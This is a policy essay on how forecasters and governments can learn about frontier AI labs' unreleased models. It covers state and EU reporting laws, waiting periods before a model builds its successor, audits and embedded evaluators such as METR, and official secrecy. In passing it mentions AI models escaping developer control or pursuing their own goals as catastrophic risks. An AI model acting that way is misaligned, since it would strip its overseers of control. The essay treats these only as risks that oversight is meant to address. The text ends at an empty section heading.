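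Both problems affect AI developers. Outsiders often don't know whether a company has a stronger unreleased model, or whether it has measured how much AI speeds up its research. Disclosure also puts a company at a disadvantage, because rivals read it too. The theory also assumes that everyone knows which results a company would like to show. But investors would welcome news of a much stronger internal model, while regulators might be alarmed by it, so a forecaster can't tell whether silence means the model is weak or very strong. In the year after GPT-4, some people took the lack of news as a sign that progress was stalling, but OpenAI was developing o1 at the time.

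A company can at least tell outsiders that it is withholding something. METR's agreement with Anthropic gave METR the right to say whether the company had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers still can't see the redacted evidence, but they know it exists, so they won't assume that METR saw only what it published.

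### Three reporting regimes

Some disclosure is now required by law. California's *SB 53*, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was the first American law to require it, and New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The European Union has a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

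| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Developers of models that took more than 10^26 FLOP to train; the main duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Large developers, with the same compute and revenue thresholds | For the safety rules, signatories whose models pose "systemic risk", by default those above 10^25 FLOP |
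| What the public gets | A safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | Much the same as in California | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to reduce risk |
| What a regulator gets | Summaries of risk from internal use; serious incidents | Summaries of risk from internal use; serious incidents | The full framework and model reports; serious incidents |
| Which regulator | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | European AI Office |
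| How often | Model reports by release; risk summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Risk summaries every three months; incidents within 72 hours | Model reports by release, with updates at least every six months for the most capable models; incidents within 2 to 15 days |
| Does internal deployment count? | Yes, for models above the compute threshold | Yes, for models above the compute threshold | Partly: reports must describe a model's use in developing other models, but a model that never reaches the EU market may escape |
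| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Under the AI Act, 3 percent of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Status in early December 2026 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Signed; takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Available since July 2025; the EU's power to fine began in August 2026 |
| Forecasting question it helps with | What can a newly released model do, and what dangers does its developer see? | The same question, plus how often serious incidents happen | How much compute did a model take, and how does its developer use it to build others? |

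*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, explains SB 53 as a response to the dilemma that acting early may lock in bad policies while waiting leaves society exposed. The law is meant to produce evidence by trusting companies to design their own safety practices and letting officials check their claims. It also protects whistleblowers. *Regulating the Frontier*, from the American Enterprise Institute (2026), covers the California and New York laws and a newer one from Illinois, all of which concern transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

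California's Legislative Analyst's Office says the state's requirements focus largely on public reporting of what AI systems can do, their intended uses, their risks and safety incidents. A forecaster can use this information to check what a released model can do. But a company may publish its report on the day of release, and by then anyone forecasting from public models has already been misled, because the company's internal models were ahead of them. New York's law will have the same weakness. It sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with California's usual 15 days, but the shorter deadline matters more for emergency response than for predicting next year's models.

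The European rules would help most with compute. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass 10^25 FLOP, which may be before training ends. The Code's standard documentation form also includes a field for training compute, which companies must give to officials only on request. An official with those figures would not have needed to infer Claude's training compute from its prices, as outsiders did. But the public doesn't get the figures, and signing the Code is voluntary. Meta declined to sign it in 2025, although the AI Act still applies to Meta.

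At Anthropic's September 2026 revenue of around $65 billion a year, the maximum European penalty would be almost $2 billion, while California's maximum for one violation would equal about eight minutes of revenue. A state penalty that small can't by itself outweigh a serious competitive disadvantage, so the California law depends on companies wanting to avoid a lawsuit and the resulting bad publicity.

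None of the three regimes requires a company to tell the public how far its best internal model is ahead of its best released one, when it will release its next model, or how much AI speeds up its research. The regimes are meant to prevent disasters, and a regulator can judge whether a model is dangerous without knowing any of those things.

### California's private summaries

The disclosure required by SB 53 that comes closest to meeting forecasters' needs is not made public. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using frontier models internally. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, for example because a model gives help with biological weapons or escapes its developer's control.

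A company that reported every three months would have sent about three summaries by December 2026. None appears to be public. The law exempts them from California's public records act, so a journalist or forecaster can't get them with an ordinary request. From January 2027 the office must publish a yearly report on serious incidents, but the report will be anonymized and aggregated, and the law doesn't require it to cover the internal-use summaries.

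The summaries may also contain little that forecasters could use. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither SB 53 nor the EU Code specifies what information about internal models a company should disclose. A company could describe its safeguards at length and mention its strongest model only by a code name. Still, a summary written for officials might be more candid than anything the company publishes. In its private risk report in August, Anthropic was less confident than in the public version that AI hadn't doubled the pace of its research.

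SB 53 has a rule that helps with the problem Dye described. A company that redacts a document it must publish has to describe the kind of information it removed and explain why, as far as it can without revealing what the redaction protects. It must also keep the unredacted version for five years. The law also bars the company from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models, except for honest and reasonable mistakes.

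California still has to employ people who can interpret what it receives. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie report, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services. Several other contributors went to organizations with a stake in the results, including one to Anthropic and one to OpenAI.

### Where to set the compute threshold

California's reporting rules exclude any model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, even if its developer has other models above that threshold. In December 2026, Sam McCandlish argued that the threshold misses capable models, since most Claude models released that year were below it. According to IT之家, he also said that relying on the threshold alone had left an incident connected with Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, outside the rules. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June it has recommended 10^25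 for large developers.

Lowering the threshold tenfold would make up for roughly a year of progress, after which legislators would have the same problem again. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of capability sixfold each year, a model as capable as today's 10^26-operation models would need only 10^25 operations about 15 months from now. If methods improved twelvefold a year, it would take 11 months. SB 53 allows for this by having California's technology department recommend updates to its definitions every year from 2027. McCandlish also wants regulators to consider what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research, which would be harder to measure than compute but wouldn't go out of date in the same way.

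David Sacks objects that a proposed 10^25 threshold would affect too many companies. In October he wrote that a draft federal bill by Anthropic would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). On November 30 he added that the costs could give richer labs an advantage over smaller developers. He also said that leading models take roughly 10^27 FLOP, about a hundred times the cutoff (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026).

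Sacks used his figure to argue about where the law should set its compute threshold. The figure may be right for the largest models, but Anthropic's disclosure four days later showed that it is misleading about how much compute a frontier developer needs. His worry about startups is more reasonable, because many companies will eventually be able to afford 10^25 FLOP as costs fall. Legislators could address this by keeping a revenue threshold like California's, which would exempt small companies from the main duties whatever the compute threshold.

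State reporting requirements could also disappear if Congress passes a weaker national law that overrides them. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (October 2026) judged Anthropic's leaked draft bill "not clearly superior to passing nothing" because it would have replaced so much state law. Amodei took a different position in November. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him as wanting federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", and strongly agrees.

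### Reports on internal models

Anthropic writes in the summary of its September measurements that "the world can’t see what’s going on inside AI labs". Researchers have drawn up two fairly detailed plans to change that. Charnock and colleagues list questions for developers in four categories: what internal models can do, how staff use them, what safeguards the company has, and how it governs the models' use. Answers to several of these questions would directly help forecasters, such as how internal models score on two benchmarks of coding and AI research, how far ahead of public models they are in important fields, and whether they typically run without human steering for minutes, hours or days.

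Because companies might not answer every question, Charnock and colleagues picked four that they thought would bring large benefits with few downsides. The questions cover the bad behavior a company monitors for and how it plans to respond, the capability gap between its internal and public models, the safeguards on its internal models, and the share of changes to its training process that a human expert reviews. Only the answer about capability would measure the internal lead. The share of changes reviewed by humans would hint at how far AI has taken over research, since it should fall as AI does more of the work unsupervised.

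A disclosure list designed for forecasters would be different. Charnock and colleagues considered asking for the time horizons of the tasks that companies currently give their internal models, but decided this was a lower priority. With that information, an outsider could compare a company's actual use of AI with METR's measurements of public models. Benchmark scores may also become less useful, because the strongest models score close to the maximum on some tests.

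How often companies report matters as much as what they report. Companies publish a system card when they release a model, so a company that holds back its best model may publish nothing about it. Charnock and colleagues would prefer a separate report every 90 days, or sooner if the company's use of internal models changes significantly. If companies published their internal scores on that schedule without delay, the latest figures would be about 45 days old on average. That is shorter than an internal lead of 2.5 months, and much shorter than one of seven or ten months.

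*Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O’Brien and colleagues, proposes a single reporting format meant to meet the requirements of California, New York and the EU. Companies would write a new report whenever they started using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and would argue in it why this use is safe. To limit the work, the report could usually cover just the most capable or most dangerous model. Information about threats posed by a company's own staff would go mainly to regulators. A common format would help outsiders compare companies, but only if the public version included capability results.

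Both plans depend on companies reporting honestly on themselves. Charnock and colleagues admit that a developer could understate its models' risks if nobody can check, but they think the incentive to mislead is weak because a written record could later embarrass the company or help a regulator. In *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, however, Moses (2026) says companies' risk reports consistently underestimate threats and omit important information. He gives high priority to making companies accept more independent evaluators.

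California may soon require developers to disclose more. In August, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53 (Chen 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). On November 18, the state published recommendations that include wider incident reporting, independent testing throughout training and deployment, and openness about automating AI research. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California 2026) also proposes giving the state power to cap recursive self-improvement.

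The legislature would have to turn most of these recommendations into law. According to Moses, California bills usually take effect the January after they pass, unless two thirds of legislators vote to treat them as urgent or the state finds another shortcut. A bill passed the usual way in 2027 would take effect in January 2028, too late to help a minister who needs to know whether AI will run most AI research by the end of 2027.

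### Waiting before a model builds its successor

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes federal legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and wider measures to control the pace of AI. The speed limit would require companies to wait before using a new model to develop a better one, initially for 60 to 90 days.

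Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version. For two weeks after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. Safety research can go ahead. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could get longer.

A waiting period for each new AI model would delay superintelligence only modestly. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the idea in the AI Futures Project's latest model of AI progress. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. If the delay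 kept growing in proportion to the wait, a one-year delay would require a wait of roughly six months for each model.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day offer absurdly small. He had compared Amodei's earlier plan to slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver should stop. After reading the new essay, he raised the slower speed in his comparison from 50 to 85.

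A waiting period on its own gives outsiders no new information. They can't check whether Anthropic waited 14 days unless they know when it finished training the model, and the company could keep the model secret throughout. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel therefore proposes also barring companies from using a model to build its successor until the public has had access to the model for at least 90 days.

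Otherwise, Patel expects the internal lead to grow. Releasing a model slows a company's research, because the company has to build safeguards and a user interface, deal with lawyers and cloud partners, and train the model in skills its own researchers don't need, such as designing slides. Releases may also become unpopular if each one threatens another group of workers. And a company that believes it is close to superintelligence has less reason to care about this year's sales. Anthropic's Model 2, which was unusually good at research but had no planned release, is an early example of what he fears.

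Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, but the public got no model of that class until Fable 5 in June. With those release dates, Patel's rule would have kept Anthropic from using such a model to improve its successors until September, more than six months later than it did. In practice the company would probably have released such a model sooner, which is what Patel wants.

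Under the rule, the public would have each model three months before the company could use it to speed up its capabilities research, which reverses the usual order. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, the AI doing that research would have a time horizon a little over half that of the best public model. Outside forecasters could then estimate how much AI was speeding up the research from models they had used themselves.

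One of Patel's concessions would weaken this benefit. He accepts that public models might have to refuse to do advanced machine-learning research, so that foreign rivals couldn't use them to build stronger AI. Outsiders then couldn't test the ability that matters most for predicting recursive self-improvement. Fable 5's safeguards have already caused a similar problem by passing some test questions to an older model. A few approved testers would need access to the version without the refusals.

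### The case for secrecy

The most serious objection to Patel's rule is that some models may be too dangerous to release. A user who tries enough prompts might bypass a model's safeguards and get help with a biological weapon. Patel replies that a company that can't control a model well enough for public use shouldn't let it build its successor. He also says that the problems a company must solve before releasing a model are a subset of those it must solve before letting the model do AI research.

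His reply works for a model that might pursue its own goals, but is weaker for misuse. An obedient model that would help anyone make a weapon is much more dangerous with a hundred million users than with a few hundred vetted employees. A company could therefore have a good reason to keep such a model internal even if it had no doubt that the model follows instructions.

But forecasters don't need the model itself. The December announcement about weaknesses in cryptography gave them enough information to update their forecasts, and because the companies withheld their methods, it helped attackers far less than releasing the model would have. A law requiring companies to publish their internal models' test scores would provide much of the forecasting benefit Patel wants, without most of the risk of misuse.

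Even if a company publishes only documents, explaining how it monitors its models or protects their weights may show thieves where its defenses are weak. An overall capability score doesn't reveal anything about those defenses. Charnock and colleagues distinguish details about defenses from a company's methods of training models to behave well, which reveal few specific vulnerabilities. They suggest sending the sensitive parts to regulators and trusted evaluators through the secure systems that auditors already use. But someone could steal the details from any recipient, so a regulator should ask only for those it will use.

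Companies have a stronger argument for withholding trade secrets. Anthropic told METR that its redactions removed information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Even a test score alone can help a rival by showing that an approach works, as OpenAI's early success with reasoning models would have done if disclosed in 2023. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing broad summaries, or giving details to regulators first and the public after a short delay. McCandlish accepted the competitive disadvantage of revealing Anthropic's training compute because he thought the issue had become too important to keep secret. But he could choose what to reveal and when, and a disclosure law would remove that choice.

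Disclosure might also speed up the race. Charnock and colleagues worry that if one company reveals a large shift of computing power towards internal research, others will feel they have to follow. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman analyzed a race in which teams can gain speed by neglecting safety. They found that the danger increased as teams learned more about one another's capabilities, because a team that knows the race is close has more reason to neglect safety. Patel believes his rule would instead make racing less intense, since a company couldn't use a secret model to pull away from the others.

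Which of them is right depends partly on what rivals already believe. A company that has heard only rumors about its rivals' internal models may overestimate their lead. Kaplan's charts put Anthropic's lead at two or three months, which may have been less alarming than the rumors. If a company were a year ahead, publishing that could make its rivals rush to catch up, although by Armstrong and his colleagues' reasoning the leader would have less reason to cut corners on safety. Reporting only to a regulator would avoid alarming rivals, but forecasters would learn nothing from it.

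Charnock and colleagues mention that compulsory reports could also discourage companies from investigating their own models, since a company that must disclose whatever it finds may prefer not to look. SB 53 carries this risk because it requires companies to summarize only the assessments they make, though they must also describe how they assess catastrophic risks in a published safety framework. Requiring every company to run the same few tests would reduce the risk, because no company could then claim to have no results.

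Delaying publication by a fixed period would protect secrets without making forecasts much worse. If every developer had to publish its best internal model's scores exactly three months after measuring them, rivals would see only old results. The constant delay wouldn't distort the doubling time that outsiders measure, and they could estimate the current time horizon by adding three months of growth. With a doubling time between 3 and 4.5 months, they would multiply the published time horizon by between 1.6 and 2. They can't make that correction reliably today, because each company decides how long to wait.

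## What governments and outside evaluators can find out

A few governments have some power to order companies to answer questions. Where they can do so, companies lose control over when they disclose information. But most of what officials and outside evaluators know about unreleased models comes from companies that voluntarily gave them access, and much of it never reaches forecasters.

| Route | Can a company refuse? | What it can reveal | What the public gets |
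|---|---|---|---|
| Order under the US Defense Production Act | Not while an order is in force; the 2023 order ended in January 2025 | Planned training runs, safety tests, large computing clusters | Nothing by default |
| EU AI Act | Only by risking a fine | Documents and the model itself | A list of models with systemic risk |
| Congressional subpoena | Only by risking contempt proceedings | Documents and testimony | Whatever the committee publishes |
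| US and UK testing institutes | Yes | Dangerous abilities, sometimes before release | Some reports, often after release |
| White House accord | Yes | Whether safety controls work | No required publication |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Yes | Internal data, tools and staff | Conclusions, plus the evidence Anthropic doesn't redact |

### The Defense Production Act rule

On October 30, 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that told the Commerce Department to collect reports from AI developers. The order used the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct American industry for national defense. A company had to describe any current or planned training that would take more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for a model trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. It also had to explain how it protected the model from theft and share the results of tests in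 which people tried to make the model do harm.

Companies with large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and total computing power. The threshold was 10^20 operations a second at a single site with fast links between the machines. That is about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the 8-bit speed Nvidia gives. Amazon's Indiana campus has about 470,000 H100 equivalents, more than nine times that number, and would meet the threshold if its network were fast enough.

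In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly and having them cover training that a company planned to start within six months. This advance notice would have been unusually helpful for forecasting, because most disclosure rules require a document only when a model comes out. But President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before the department had finished the rule.

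By 2026 the order would not have covered most new Claude models because they fell below its threshold, but officials would have heard about Anthropic's clusters and perhaps its few largest training runs.

Trump revoked the order but did not change the law behind it. Section 705 of the act lets the president demand information by regulation or subpoena, and the Commerce Department has long used it to survey defense suppliers. A president could ask AI developers the same questions again, as long as Congress keeps renewing that part of the act. Critics of Biden's order said he had stretched a law about defense supplies to cover the safety of commercial software, and a new order would probably face the same objection in court.

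Forecasters would see little of what such an order produced. If a company asks for confidentiality, the act forbids officials from publishing its information unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defense.

### What the European Commission can demand

The European Commission has broader powers under the AI Act, which it has been able to use since August 2, 2026. It can require a developer to supply documents about a general-purpose model. If the documents aren't enough to determine whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission is investigating a risk to the EU as a whole, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model through the interface customers use or by other technical means, including source code. A panel of independent scientists can also prompt an investigation by sending the Commission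 a formal alert.

A developer that refuses access or gives misleading answers risks the same maximum fine as one that breaks the act's other rules for these models. So the Commission can in principle send outside experts to examine a model even if the developer objects to them.

The EU's powers under the AI Act are weakest for the models that forecasters know least about. The act may not cover a model that never reaches the EU market, and if it does, officials may lack the evidence to show this.

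The act also requires officials to protect trade secrets, and does not require the Commission to announce a request for documents or publish the results of an evaluation. Outsiders may therefore not know when it has used these powers. However, the Commission does have to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. A new name on the list would suggest that a model had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, but not how much more. If the Commission added models as soon as developers notified it, the list could reveal a model before its release.

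### Congressional subpoenas

Congressional committees can subpoena documents and testimony that bear on possible legislation. A company that refuses risks a contempt citation and a court case. It can't count on being allowed to withhold trade secrets from a committee, and the Constitution protects members of Congress from being sued over what they disclose in official proceedings. Of the ways to compel disclosure, a congressional subpoena is the most likely to give forecasters access to a company's internal documents.

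But congressional investigations are slow. The House Judiciary Committee began investigating the big technology companies in June 2019. In July 2020, 13 months later, it published emails in which Mark Zuckerberg discussed buying Instagram. If AI time horizons doubled every 3.6 months, they would grow about twelvefold in 13 months. If a committee subpoenaed a developer's latest test scores in January 2027, the scores might be mostly out of date by the time it published them.

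Even old information could help forecasters. The Congress that meets in January 2027 could ask every frontier developer when it finished pretraining each model since 2024, when staff first used it, and when it was released to the public. Those dates would reveal few secrets that rivals could still use. Outsiders could use them to check whether developers' internal lead over public models has been growing, and so whether the doubling time measured from public models is right. Forecasters would learn much less from hearings about job losses or about chatbots and children.

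### Testing by invitation

In November 2023, the US and UK governments set up institutes to test AI models. The US institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Neither it nor the UK institute, now the AI Security Institute, began with legal power to demand a model, and both depend on companies' goodwill. But their staff can try their own questions on models that the public can't use, which a forecaster reading a company's announcement can't do.

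The institutes' first joint reports came out after the models were already on sale, too late to give forecasters any warning. Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on October 22, 2024, and the institutes published their results four weeks later. OpenAI released the full version of o1 on December 5, and the institutes' report followed 13 days later. The tests covered software and AI development as well as biology and hacking, so officials had some evidence on the questions forecasters care about most before forecasters could read it.

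The British institute has since shared more of what it learns by pooling its results. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, drew on two years of tests of more than 30 models. It reported, for example, that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete on its own was doubling about every eight months. Pooling makes it hard for a company's rivals to learn much about any one model. If the institute included unreleased models and updated the figures every few months, forecasters could see at least part of the internal trend.

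### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) explains that Trump had ordered federal agencies that day to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so the term in the accord's name is not a claim about the technology. The document is two pages long, including a page of signatures.

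The agreement describes four layers of controls, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment "during training and deployment", especially in hacking, biology and chemistry, and make sure that models don't break into systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator should check it independently. An independent committee of the board should receive everyone's reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

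The accord had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force in December. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX each agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls by December 31, 2026. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee, but no date is given for the auditors to finish.

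The commitments are voluntary, though Trump called them morally binding. He told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Londono (2026) is more supportive in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute. He calls the framework a positive step in many ways and sees a path towards a standard for self-regulation, but he thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

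A company that keeps the first promise will have a running record of what its models can do during training, which is almost exactly what outside forecasters lack. But the reports go to the company's own board, and none of the four layers includes publishing them. The auditor judges whether the controls work, so even if an audit goes well, the public could learn nothing from it about how capable the model was. Companies may tell the task force more in private, but the director of national intelligence chairs it, and intelligence officials generally don't publish what they hear.

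The roadmaps may be the most useful part for forecasters. If a company announced that it needed a particular safeguard by June, outsiders could guess that it expected to have a model dangerous enough to require it by about then. Outsiders could learn much less from a vague roadmap, and the companies decide how specific to be.

### Six evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic went further than the accord. In September, Amodei promised a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. They would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trains them. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

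In October the company announced that it had started giving this access to METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and mentions early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Accenture's part is the most expensive. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building this kind of evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). According to the same announcement, there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund the evaluators.

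News reports differed on how freely METR could publish. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reported that Anthropic could not veto METR's conclusions, while EconoTimes stressed that Anthropic could require redactions. Both are right, and the difference between a veto and redactions matters a lot to forecasters, because in November they could read METR's main conclusions but not most of the evidence behind them.

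Forecasters still got those conclusions only a week after METR finished its work at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny gives October 29 as the last day of that work, and METR published on November 5. No government route described here has produced anything comparable that quickly.

Outsiders can also learn something from an evaluator's conclusion when the evidence behind it stays secret. Suppose an outsider thought there was a 30 percent chance that Anthropic was improving its models at least twice as fast as before, and believed METR would be three times as likely to report a doubling if this were true as if it were false. METR's report should then raise the outsider's estimate to 56 percent. If the outsider suspected that METR was too close to Anthropic, and thought the report only one and a half times as likely if the claim were true, the estimate would rise to just 39 percent. So METR's independence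 matters to forecasters as well as to regulators.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and too many ties to Anthropic, and because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges says an accountant with ties that close would probably have to give up the audit. Anthropic's own test of independence includes holding no equity in the company, but that requirement doesn't cover friendships.

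Anthropic can remove its embedded evaluators, which a bank can't do to its supervisors, so the comparison with banks is generous to Anthropic. Amodei now proposes writing embedded evaluators into federal law, which could end that power if the law also specified who appoints them. Until then, METR has some reason to avoid conflict with Anthropic.

METR's published work suggests that it will disagree with Anthropic anyway. It agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but it doubted the early-warning threshold and objected to the public claim that AI had not yet doubled the pace of research. According to Brinsa, METR calculated from the private risk report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Publishing this about a company whose offices it works in shows some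 independence of judgment, but it doesn't show what METR would do if a harsher finding put its access at risk.

Redaction seems the bigger problem for forecasting. In October Anthropic gave compute and training information as examples of what was too commercially sensitive to share publicly. Seven weeks later it published compute information about its 2026 models while arguing for a lower legal threshold. What a company calls commercially sensitive can therefore depend on its aims at the time. An evaluator who had seen the figures but had to accept the October judgment could not have corrected outsiders' estimates.

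### Four levels of assurance

How reliable an evaluator's conclusions are also depends on how much the evaluator had to take on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to make this explicit. At the first level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. This was the best level of auditing that existed in January 2026, and the paper recommends it as a baseline for all frontier AI, which it defines as systems no more than a year behind the best.

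At the second level, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. Auditors would take less for granted at each level, and at the fourth they could rule out that the company was deceiving them about anything important.

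METR's work at Anthropic looks closest to the second level. It had wide access but no way to prove that Anthropic had shown it everything, so a forecaster can't treat its assessment as proof that Anthropic had no stronger model. A hidden model seems fairly unlikely at Anthropic, which invited the evaluators in and has published a good deal about its internal models. The possibility would matter more if a government relied on audits to enforce a slowdown, because a company breaking the rules would have a strong reason to hide its best model.

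Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors examine internal deployment, training processes and the division of compute, which are the right areas for forecasting. They also warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as systems change, and want auditors to withdraw findings automatically once the assumptions behind them fail. A forecaster could learn something from a withdrawal without seeing any test scores, for example if an auditor retracted a finding that a company's models couldn't do some dangerous task.

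But the full audit report would go to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public might get a summary or a redacted version. Brundage and colleagues consider much of this secrecy legitimate. Several of them work for organizations that assess AI companies, including METR and Apollo Research, and these organizations would get more work if such audits became common. Their paper proposes safeguards against conflicts of interest, such as standard contracts that stop companies from choosing an auditor they expect to be lenient, and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditing and industry.

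Auditors could help forecasters more by repeating their assessments. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that repeatable tests and expertise matter alongside access. METR's October assessment gives a single, very uncertain estimate of the speed-up. A second assessment in April 2027, using the same methods, could show whether the speed-up was growing even if neither estimate was precise, because many of the errors would be the same both times.

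### When officials know first

Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in widely used cryptography, and US officials heard about them before the public did. Outsiders don't know how much earlier. During that time, an official could have predicted that companies would hurry to replace their encryption, while an equally skilled outsider could base a forecast only on the old plans.

Delaying public disclosure was reasonable in this case because anyone who learned the methods early might have used them against systems that were still vulnerable.

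One objection is that officials can make policy on evidence that voters can't examine, and may be tempted to exploit what they know. The US National Security Agency has kept technical knowledge from the public before. In 1974, IBM researchers working on a US encryption standard discovered a powerful way of attacking ciphers and kept it secret at the agency's request. Academics published the method only around 1990. The agency also reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years before warning the company. By then someone had stolen the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw, and attackers used that tool in the WannaCry attack of 2017.

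One reply is that without the government, only the companies would have known. Officials at least answer to voters, and they can warn hospitals and banks. I am inclined to accept this for a flaw that engineers can fix, because the reason for secrecy weakens as they fix it.

The argument is weaker for general facts about AI progress, such as how far ahead the best unreleased model is, because no fix will ever make them safe to publish and officials could keep withholding them indefinitely.

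Bank supervision, Amodei's own comparison, shows both what officials gain from confidential information and how they can share it. Supervisors' ratings of individual banks are confidential. In *Is Bank Supervision Central to Monetary Policy?* (1999), the economists Joe Peek, Eric Rosengren and Geoffrey Tootell found that those ratings would have improved forecasts of inflation and unemployment. Officials with access to the ratings therefore had an advantage in forecasting the wider economy.

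In May 2009, the Federal Reserve published the results of stress tests on the 19 largest American bank companies. It had used confidential data to estimate how each would cope with a deeper recession. It announced that ten of them needed a total of about $75 billion more capital. Investors got these conclusions without seeing the banks' loan files.

An AI testing institute could do something similar by publishing a quarterly figure for how many months the best unreleased model it had tested was ahead of the best public one. It wouldn't have to name the company or describe the model. Rivals might guess whose model it was, since there are so few frontier developers, but rounding the figure to the nearest month would limit what they learned. The institute could only report on models companies had shown it, so the figure would be a minimum unless the law required companies to show their best.

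Until someone publishes such a figure, a minister can make inquiries that a superforecaster can't. A British minister could ask the AI Security Institute whether its testers have seen anything to support the engineer's 60 percent. Tests of AI's hacking and biology skills would not settle how soon AI will run most AI research, so the minister should also ask Anthropic for permission to hear, in confidence, the evidence that METR had to leave out.

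## Whistleblowers, leaks and trading on inside knowledge

If Anthropic refuses the minister's request, the engineer may still want to talk. Employees can take what they know to an authority or a journalist without the company's permission, and a few seem to have used inside knowledge to bet on prediction markets. The law gives the most protection to reports made to officials, but officials rarely publish them, so forecasters learn least from these reports.

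### What an employee may report

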